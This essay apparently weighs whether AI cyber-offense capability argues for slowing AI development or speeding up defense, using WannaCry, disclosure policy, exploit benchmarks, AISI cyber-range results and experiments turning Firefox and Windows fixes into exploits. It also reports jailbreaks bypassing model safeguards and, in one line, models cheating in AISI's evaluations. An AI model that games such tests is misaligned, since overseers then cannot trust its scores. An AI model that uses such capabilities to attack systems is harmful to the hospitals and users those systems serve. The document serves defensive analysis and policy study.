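# AI cyber offense: a reason to slow AI development or to speed up defense?

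## What is the choice, and how does a software flaw become an attack?

AI cyber offense is the use of artificial intelligence to break into computer systems in order to steal from them, spy on them or disable them. A break-in often starts with a mistake in software. AI models (here, mostly the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants) can now find such mistakes and write working code that exploits them. Defenders want the same skill because they have to find a mistake before they can repair it, and a model that can trace how an attack would work can also help write the repair.

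The same AI skill helps both attackers and defenders, so people can use it to argue for opposite policies. One argument is that each new model makes attacks easier, so AI developers should slow down until hospitals, water companies and everyone else are better protected. The other is that defenders should get each new model as early as possible because it helps them find software flaws sooner, and a delay only leaves those flaws in place. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review for US policymakers, offers some support for both. Its experts expect AI to favor attackers in the near term, because an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to guard all of them. They also expect attackers' work to be easier to speed up than defenders' work, which involves coordinating teams and installing changes without breaking anything. Over the longer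 term, they think AI could make defense fundamentally stronger, provided that investment and coordination keep up.

To choose between the two policies, or to mix them sensibly, one has to know what happens between a programmer's mistake and a break-in.

### One flaw, from mistake to attack

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make the software do something its owner does not want. Many bugs, such as a misplaced button, are not vulnerabilities because an attacker can't use them. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it are separate tasks, and the second can be much harder.

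The flaw behind WannaCry, a May 2017 attack, went through every stage of this process, and most of the dates are public. WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. It spread from machine to machine on its own by exploiting a mistake in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files between computers.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) most likely found the flaw in Microsoft's code, according to Schneier on Security's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, an essay from the month of the attack. A government that finds a flaw can tell the software's maker, so that everyone gets a fix, or it can keep quiet and use the flaw for spying. The NSA kept quiet and reportedly used the flaw, code-named EternalBlue, for more than five years. During that time it was a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix available yet, often because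 the maker does not know about it.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained a set of stolen NSA tools, including EternalBlue. When the agency realized this, it warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. About a month later, the Shadow Brokers put the tools online, where anyone could download a finished exploit.

The fix turned the flaw into an N-day, a vulnerability that is already public or fixed but still present on systems that lack the fix. A fix ends the danger for people who install it, but it can increase the danger for those who don't. As *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains, an attacker can compare the old version of a program with the repaired one to find the mistake.

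The WannaCry ransomware struck on Friday 12 May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released its fix. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which details the effects on England's National Health Service (NHS). The health service's IT body had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospitals to install the fix, but nobody at the center knew whether they had, because no formal check existed. The attack locked 34 hospital trusts out of devices, disrupted another 46, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five trusts had to send ambulances elsewhere. Officials identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and extrapolated a total of about 19,494. The damage would have been worse if a security researcher had not found and triggered a "kill switch" in the ransomware that evening.

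Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which the March fix covered. Some trusts did still run Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer repaired, and some MRI scanners had XP built in, where only the vendor could update it. Better firewall settings would also have kept the attack out, with or without the fix. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft complained that so many machines were still open to attack two months after the fix, but conceded that updates can be "a formidable practical challenge" for many customers.

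So by the spring of 2017 the flaw had been found and the repair written, but defenders still had to get the repair onto the machines. WannaCry's makers didn't need to be good at finding flaws, because the NSA had found this one and the Shadow Brokers had given its work away. An AI model that finds flaws and writes exploits could spare attackers the same work without any theft. With such a model, Microsoft might have found the mistake years earlier.

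### The steps in between, and how people keep count

Security staff divide the work that follows the discovery of a flaw into triage and remediation. Triage is checking whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious, and someone has to do it for every report, including the worthless ones. Remediation is removing a confirmed flaw from running systems by writing, testing, releasing and installing a fix.

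The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to attackers and its arrival on users' systems. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) measures it from the fix's release. The gap can start earlier for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, because the repaired code often appears in public before the finished update does. A related measure, time-to-exploit, runs from the release of a fix to the first known attack, and is negative if the attack comes first. For WannaCry, the result depends on which attack is counted. The ransomware came 59 days after the fix, but the NSA had started using the flaw about five years before the fix existed, so counting from the NSA's use gives a negative figure.

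The industry gives publicly known flaws a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, made up of a year and a serial number. The WannaCry flaw is CVE-2017-0144. A CVE number means only that a flaw is on record; attackers may never use it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) therefore keeps a far shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. It adds a flaw "based on evidence of active exploitation," according to a notice in Cal Poly's *US CERT Current Activity*. Under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, federal agencies must rank their repairs by whether a flaw is in the catalog, how exposed the affected system is, whether attackers can automate the exploit and how much damage they could do with it. Agencies have three days to fix some flaws that are in the catalog and open to automated attack. The catalog is an incomplete record of what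 attackers do, because it can include only flaws that somebody noticed being exploited.

### Coordinated disclosure and the 90-day limit

A well-meaning person who finds a flaw still has to decide whom to tell, and when. Publishing at once informs attackers at the same moment as users, but if the finder tells only the maker, the maker may leave the flaw unfixed. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, gives the maker time to produce a fix, and publishes the details afterwards. The customary limit is 90 days, which Google's security research team Project Zero made popular, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

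The deadline is meant to put pressure on makers. The team had worried that fixes were taking too long, and open-ended arrangements had not helped. With the deadline in place, Project Zero (2019) counted 1,629 flaws that makers fixed within 90 days, 238 that they fixed in a 14-day grace period, and only 60 for which the details came out with no fix available. From 2021 the team added time for users to install the fix before the details came out. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a maker released a fix on day 47, the details came out on day 77. If it had no fix by day 90, they generally came out anyway. For a flaw already under attack, the deadline was seven days instead of 90.

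That arrangement is changing quickly. On 13 November 2026 Silvanovich announced that Project Zero would publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the maker, whether or not it had been fixed, and that the limit would fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Three days later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cut its own limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting on 1 January 2027. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic says it no longer believes the old norms' assumptions that fixes move at human speed and that a second party is unlikely to find the same flaw independently (rediscovery).

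Shorter limits increase the risk that details come out before the maker is ready. Software makers told Project Zero that a sudden cut would cause this and that some of them might stop trying to meet the deadline, so the team is shortening it in steps. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if a maker is making progress. It also commits the company to having a human researcher confirm findings before reporting them, and to agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it many findings.

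The two organizations disagree about what should happen once a fix exists. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the fix. Silvanovich thinks such a wait is nearly pointless, because attackers can work out the flaw from the fix, and that it may give users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero's new rule has no separate installation period. Details of a flaw fixed on day 47 now stay private until day 90, longer than before, while details of one fixed on day 89 stay private for only one more day.

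### Four speeds, and who controls them

AI has at least four speeds that matter here, though people who argue for slowing down or for racing ahead often talk as if it had only one.

One part of the choice is the pace of training, or how quickly developers build more capable models. A pause on large training runs would slow it, and export controls on AI chips slow it for the countries they target. Another is the release date, since a developer can finish a model and hold it back. A third is access, meaning who may use the model and with which safeguards. The last is use, meaning how quickly defenders put a model to work on real systems. Developers have the least say over use, since a hospital with no security staff, for example, gains very little from permission to use a model.

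Several recent policies have slowed one of these while speeding up another. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public and gave it to selected organizations to secure their software. The model was already trained; the company held back general release so that some defenders could start early. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research law, reported that in June OpenAI limited a preview of its GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers after two White House offices asked it to. A September issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) described Google restricting its Gemini Cyber model to vetted defenders. Such arrangements are called trusted access, and it would be misleading to describe them as either a slowdown in AI development or a race.

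Defenders can also benefit from a model without having access to it. Anthropic runs a free service, OSS Scanner, that checks important open-source projects with the company's strongest models and sends the findings to the maintainers. According to Anthropic, the maintainers don't have to run the model themselves. But a tight access rule can shut out a small company's only security engineer along with criminals.

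How well access controls work depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls and customers send in requests, so the developer can refuse some of them, watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download, modify and run it. The developer cannot see what people do with it or take it back, and users can remove its safeguards. Open weights also help defenders, who can run the model on their own machines without showing their code to an outside company.

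One company's restrictions therefore work only until someone else publishes the weights of a comparable model, or until a thief leaks a model's weights as the Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's tools. The National Academies reviewers similarly think that access controls, chip export controls and limits on distribution may gain time but probably won't last.

### Three quantities

Whether bought time is worth much turns on how fast attackers gain the capability, how fast defenders remove flaws, and how many flaws remain. A crude sum shows how these fit together. Suppose a new model can find *N* flaws that earlier tools missed. Defenders get the model first and remove *r* flaws a month, where a flaw counts as removed only once the fix is installed. Attackers get an equally good model *T* months later. On that day the number of flaws still open to them is

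*N* − *rT*

or zero, if defenders have finished by then. Take some invented numbers. With 1,000 flaws, 100 removals a month and a head start of three months, attackers find 700 flaws waiting. Doubling the head start to six months brings that down to 400, a large gain. If defenders manage only 10 removals a month, the same doubling takes the total from 970 to 940, which hardly seems worth the trouble. It hardly matters either if there are 100,000 flaws to begin with, and in that case the money might do more good in defenses that limit the damage from flaws nobody has found.

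The sum ignores, among other things, that some flaws are far more dangerous than others, that programmers keep writing new ones, and that an attacker may need only one. It still helps compare the policies, because *T* is the time between the chosen defenders' date and the attackers' date. Restricting access pushes back only the attackers' date, so *T* grows. Delaying the training of a model pushes back both dates. If it pushes them back equally, *T* doesn't change, and the delay helps only if defenders use the extra months to remove flaws with the tools they already have or to get better at installing fixes. Faster use by defenders raises *r* directly.

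People who expect attackers to get the capability soon, whatever any one developer does, will doubt that working on *T* helps much and will focus on *r*. Others will doubt that *r* can rise quickly, because they expect hospitals to keep patching as they did in 2017, and will want more time from any available source.

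## How good is AI at finding and exploiting software flaws?

AI hacking involves at least three skills: finding a flaw, building an exploit for it, and carrying an attack through a whole network until the attacker controls the machines that matter. A model can be good at one and mediocre at another. Defenders mainly want the first skill. Attackers can do without it when a flaw is already public, and the second skill then matters most. The third determines how much damage an attacker can do from a single point of entry.

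Most of the evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in September and November.

### Building an exploit

Exploiting flaws is the skill with the best tests, because researchers can give a model a known flaw and have a computer check whether the resulting attack works. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built one benchmark, ExploitBench, from 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of Chrome and Edge that runs the code in web pages. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the results, ExploitBench is harder than earlier benchmarks, which mostly asked for a "proof-of-concept" that shows a flaw exists but may be useless to an attacker. ExploitBench divides the work into 16 capabilities, from triggering the flaw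 to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code they like. V8's internal defenses stay on. The model gets the flawed software, the fix and up to 300 turns, and a program scores the result.

Every model could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41, while no other model did so on any of them in the standard set-up. One other model succeeded on two flaws with its own proprietary tooling. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but the benchmark's developers checked the transcripts. Lee recognized the approach in one of the exploits, having once discussed it with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the same flaw. The two had dismissed it as too complex.

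ExploitGym, a second academic benchmark, is much broader. It has 898 repaired flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and other widely used programs, and its basic version allows two hours per flaw with some standard protections switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, did so in 15. Including successes through other flaws raises the totals to 226 and 36. The score of 157 out of 898 understates Mythos Preview's ability, since many of the flaws can't lead to code execution. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the AI research group Epoch AI, reports that the benchmark's developers think 60–70% of them can. If the true share is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the flaws that can lead to code execution.

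Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview scored roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

The jump didn't stay unusual for long. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. A test can't measure how good a model is once the model gets a perfect score, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points to a lower score in the same results, 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Astra may have seen some of the older flaws in training, or the recent ones may be harder to exploit; the scores alone don't show which. Either way, 39% is probably the better guide to how well the model exploits new flaws. On ExploitGym it scored 42.4%.

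### Finding the flaw in the first place

AI's ability to find flaws is much harder to measure. Epoch AI could not find a public benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve, so it relied on circumstantial evidence. The number of serious flaws made public jumped in April and May, just after the start of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for defenders. But Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in free usage. Suddenly spending that much on looking for flaws will uncover more of them, and an older model might have done nearly as well on the same budget.

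The skeptics have some evidence for this. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic used to show off Mythos Preview. Recognizing a flaw that someone else has found can be much easier than searching a large program for it, so AISLE's result doesn't show that the small models would have found these flaws unaided. But the result makes it plausible that many cheap searches could partly replace one expensive search.

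The other awkward case is curl, a code library for transferring data and one of the most heavily checked pieces of software. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl may have had hardly any flaws left to find, but that would support the skeptics, because it would mean the earlier tools had already found them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and rated the model as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

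Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, that earlier models were too, and that public evidence is not enough to tell how much better it is for the same money. Its clearer advantages are that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Both come partly from its skill at exploits, since building a working attack shows that the flaw is real. For a maintainer with many reports to triage, this may be more useful than a longer list of findings.

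One benchmark, SCONE-bench, does test finding and exploiting flaws together. It uses smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues gave every model eight tries at each of 12 contracts that had been hit by real attacks in 2026, too late for any of the models to have seen the attacks in training. Only Mythos Preview broke into all 12, taking a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. This favors Mythos, but 12 contracts is a small sample, and searching a contract for flaws is very different from searching a browser.

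Since then discovery has become cheaper, at least in one test. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of seven publicly available models on a critical V8 zero-day that was not in their training data. One model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. The models still couldn't find the flaw in May, but finding it cost $43 in July, and in September one model found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells AI flaw-finding, and the test covered only one flaw, which the testers knew was there. Real attackers don't know where the next critical flaw is, so they would have to pay for many searches that find nothing, though at about $4 each they could afford quite a few.

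There is also evidence from targets with no known answer prepared in advance. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own. The testing firm Irregular judged in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit high-impact flaws across a range of targets, enough to pose a meaningful risk to real systems. However, it did not succeed against fully hardened systems.

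### Taking over a network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether AI models can carry out whole attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In its range "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a small company's network and must complete 32 steps to take it over fully. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

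OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish, in two of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of 10. The same version completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of 10. With so few attempts, the differences between two, three and six don't mean much. It matters more that two companies' models could now complete an attack on a weakly defended network, which no model could do weeks earlier.

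The qualification "weakly defended" matters because The Last Ones had no defenders watching the network and none of the usual defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. A real intruder who sets off alarms risks being thrown out. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Tests on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, partly answer that question. AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. It imitates the network of a research company, with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberate weak path for the model to discover. The models had one instruction,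 to gain administrative control of the research section, and no hints.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

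Some of this success came from a badly configured router. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, a stage AISI had meant them to face. This made the test easier by an unknown amount, though the models still had to beat the hardened systems inside to get their perfect score.

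AISI lists other gaps. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, the software lacked fixes from September 2026 onward, and the goal was narrow. The simulation had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice the intrusion and respond. This last gap seems the most important to measure, because there is some reason to think the models are weaker at evasion. When Irregular tested evasion, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52%, barely above the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, while the score for flaw research and exploitation rose from 85% to 100% between the two models. A watchful security team might stop attacks that no one was there to oppose on Zero Energy.

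Other differences make the range harder to attack than a real network. It had no old, forgotten machines and no real users who might click on the wrong link. AISI also says that bigger budgets, better tooling or a human steering the model could all improve the results. In July, however, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could inflate their scores.

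### What "Critical" means

OpenAI rates its own models for cyber risk, and GPT-6 Astra was the first to get the top rating, "Critical". Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated "High". Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

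Zero Energy bears on the second, and AISI said its results support the rating for both Astra models. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, which points the other way. Both findings can hold if Zero Energy, which had a router mistake and no security team, falls short of "fully hardened". OpenAI at first said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. That seems the right standard for a safety rating, since waiting for proof would mean waiting for a successful attack on someone's hardened system.

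The rating describes what a model can do with its safeguards off, and AISI also tested Astra that way. Despite the rating, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to paying customers and relied on safeguards to block misuse. OpenAI tested those safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 requests still got through, and an attacker can try more than once.

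### Was Mythos an exception?

Some people suspected marketing when Anthropic called Mythos Preview a leap. GPT-5.5 seemed about as capable, and its release had not led to a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said that frontier capabilities "remain on trend".

Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement to confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some comparisons used an early version whose performance was close to GPT-5.5's. Models were also scoring near the maximum on many of the first benchmarks, so a stronger model could not score much higher. On newer, harder tests, the April version did better than GPT-5.5. It was about seven months ahead of trend, compared with about three for GPT-5.5, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

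Later results make some of the doubts look hard to sustain. A second company's models have gone further, which weakens the suspicion that these abilities were mostly hype. The hope that AI can beat only badly defended networks also looks weaker, except where someone is monitoring the network, which is a large exception. The doubt about discovery remains. GPT-6 Astra's zero-day finds in the autumn don't show whether Mythos Preview found more flaws per dollar in the spring than the tools curl had already used.

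The same results also suggest that Mythos was not special. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that attack skills increasingly arise as a by-product of models getting better at programming and working independently. If so, any developer that builds a better coding assistant should expect it to be better at cyber attacks too.

### A moving target

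AISI also tracks progress by "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human experts' time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months at 80% reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, and that AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump. Zero Energy isn't measured on the same scale, but it gives no sign of a slowdown.

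Even a doubling time of 4.7 months is short enough to upset most plans. At that rate the time horizon grows by about half during a 90-day disclosure period, and more than triples in the eight months from April to December. In the crude sum *N* − *rT*, *N* counts only the flaws that one particular model can find. Defenders who had spent those eight months removing everything Mythos Preview could find would still have to start on whatever Astra can find and Mythos could not. Their earlier work would still help, because the flaws they removed are gone for every attacker.

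Fixed thresholds go out of date just as quickly. A rule written in April to restrict any model that could complete The Last Ones would have covered only Mythos Preview at first, then a second company's model within weeks. A hospital that judged itself safe in April because AI had beaten only weakly defended networks would need to redo that assessment now, and the NCSC has urged organizations to revisit theirs. Plans are safer when tied to a test and a date for repeating it, though tests also become too easy. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. OpenAI had released both models by the time AISI published the result.

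## How quickly does a published fix become an attack?

Attackers can compare a program before and after a fix, a technique security researchers call "patch diffing", instead of searching millions of lines for a flaw that may not be there. They still have to work out why the old code was dangerous and build an exploit for machines that haven't been updated.

That remaining work used to be slow, and few people could do it. Xiao and colleagues report that the public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking products, took about two weeks, and that 16 of the 25 flaws in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant took a month or more to exploit. Releasing updates monthly and taking a few weeks to install them cautiously made sense while attackers needed that long.

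### From fix to exploit in the laboratory

In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much of this delay AI removes. They began with Firefox because it is close to the best case for defenders. The browser downloads updates automatically, and the user only has to restart it. But Mozilla adds each fix to its public code before releasing the version that contains it, and the median gap for the fixes in this test was 19 days.

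The test used 18 security fixes to SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. For each fix, the model received the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of SpiderMonkey from before and after the fix. It had no access to the internet or Mozilla's private bug reports. It first had to crash the old copy without crashing the new one, which showed it had found the right flaw. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 flaws, taking about 12 minutes for the first. Claude Opus 4.8 did it for 11, and the older Opus 4.5 for two.

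The models then had to turn a crash into an exploit by using the flaw to read a secret from a file that SpiderMonkey should not be able to reach. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 built two, and two other models built one each. An attacker who ran Mythos Preview when that first fix appeared would have had an exploit 18 days before users could install the repair, which Mozilla released in Firefox 148.

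The task was easier than a real attack in two ways. The researchers chose the security fixes for the model, while a real attacker has to find them among many ordinary changes. They also tested SpiderMonkey by itself, without the protections of the rest of the browser.

The second half of the experiment used Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. The model had to work from the finished programs, which is much harder because they lack most of the names and structure that make code easier to follow. Xiao and colleagues picked 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system. All were from January and February 2026, too recent for the models to have seen in training. Mythos Preview could crash the machine with 18 of them, for about $2,200 in total. With eight, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the computer. Those eight attacks cost $15,700, or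 about $2,000 each. No other model gained full control with any of the flaws, though Opus 4.8 came close.

An attacker could use these Windows flaws only after gaining access to a limited account on the machine some other way. The attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, none of which the experiment tested. Even so, the results make it harder to decide which fixes can wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, and it gained full control with one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

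In June, an attacker could not simply sign up for Mythos Preview, but by October that mattered much less. Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a similar experiment with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released in August by the Chinese company Z.ai. This test was much closer to a real attack. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (KIberblick, 2026), a German summary of the full study, the model received a released version of Firefox, some simple tools and whatever information was public on the release date. It was told once to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and had no further help. Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements until they ship, so the model had to work out which changes were security fixes.

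GLM 5.3 also had to attack the whole browser, by building a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took about 12 of the 48 hours allowed, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

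The attack cost more than the $1,000 figure suggests. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, or at least about $17,000 for each of the six releases. A criminal starting from nothing would also have to pay for some of this preparation, but only once, and could then attack each new release for about $1,000.

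In the most recent versions, the published fix gave GLM 5.3 a way into the browser's memory, but the browser's other protections still kept it away from the file. To get past them, it used a separate, unpublished flaw, which it found again in every attempt. The description "turned a fix into an exploit" is therefore also only partly right for these versions. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The researchers expect the repair to make similar attacks considerably harder, at least for a while.

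The same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. Chrome may be harder to attack, or Epoch AI's set-up may have suited Firefox better. Ament and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from the failure, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

No company hosting GLM 5.3 blocked any of the work, which the researchers had presented to the model as a security exercise. That fits with a finding by researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

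### How long installation takes

Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates across an organization's computers in stages, is relatively fast. According to Xiao and colleagues, it typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of the machines and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any machine received the update.

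Most organizations are far slower. According to the summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the median time to fully fix a flaw was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before. These figures cover only flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, which organizations have the most reason to fix quickly. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%.

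The same research also produced a much shorter repair time. Saeed Abbasi works at Qualys, the security company that supplied more than a billion of Verizon's records. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, puts the median time from detection to repair at nine days, the same as before. The figures probably differ because the nine days apply to a flaw on a single machine, while the 43 days run until an organization has repaired every machine with that flaw. An attacker may need only one machine that the organization has missed, so 43 days is the better guide to the danger. Even 43 days may be too low, because the count starts when a scanner detects the flaw, which can be well after the fix came out.

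The slowdown seems to come from a growing workload rather than laziness. The full report, Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), shows that the median organization had 16 of these flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Qualys's records of such flaws on individual machines rose from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025, across about the same number of organizations. Organizations are repairing more flaws than ever, but 35% remained open after 28 days, up from 27% a year earlier.

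A week after detection, 60–70% of these flaws are still open, regardless of the year or how experienced the organization is. Verizon suggests that this might be close to the limit of how fast organizations can patch. Abbasi argues that no amount of extra staff or tools can close the gap without automated repair. Qualys sells security software, so some skepticism is warranted. In its data, three years of extra effort didn't improve the first week's results, which is worrying but doesn't rule out future improvement.

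These figures also predate Mythos Preview, and the number of fixes has kept growing. Microsoft released more than 600 in July 2026, a record, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*.

When installation is this slow, further gains in the speed of building exploits add little risk. If an organization needs 43 days to install a fix everywhere, attackers who take 30 days to build an exploit have 13 days left to use it, and attackers who take two days have 41. Cutting the two days to an hour gives them only about two more. So a slow organization faces most of the added risk from faster exploits once a model can build one in a couple of days, as GLM 5.3 has already done for Firefox. A better model would still be more dangerous, because it could build exploits from fixes that a weaker model can't. But saving a few more hours matters mainly for people who install updates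 within days, such as most browser users.

### What attackers have actually done

Neither experiment shows how fast real attackers work. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, which Google owns. It put the average time-to-exploit at 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates −7 days for 2025. For the years between 2018 and 2024, xm4ch1ne's *The find-fix asymmetry*, a page on a personal site, lists 44 days for 2020, 32 for 2021–22 and five for 2023.

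The average in this series is negative because it combines N-days with zero-days, and every zero-day pulls it down. Someone who attacks a flaw a week before its fix exists can't have learned about it from the fix, so the series doesn't show that attackers now turn fixes into attacks 70 days faster than they did in 2018.

The average time between a fix and the first attack depends heavily on the mix of zero-days and N-days. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on a Google security forum, reports that Mandiant studied 138 exploited flaws from 2023, of which 97 (about 70%) were zero-days and 41 were N-days. In an example with invented timings and about the same split, attackers exploit 70 zero-days an average of 10 days before the fix and 30 N-days an average of 20 days after it, so the overall average is −1 day. That average drops to −7 days if attackers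 start exploiting every N-day on the day the fix comes out. It also drops to −7 days if attackers get no faster but zero-days make up 90 of the 100 flaws. The average is the same in both cases, but only the first would mean that fixes had become more dangerous.

The series also covers only flaws with detected attacks. That excludes the great majority of published flaws, so the series doesn't show how long a typical flaw goes without an attack. If defenders get better at spotting zero-day attacks, the average falls even if attackers change nothing. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* mentions better detection as one possible reason for the large share of zero-days in 2023. Google warns that its zero-day numbers may still change as researchers discover past incidents.

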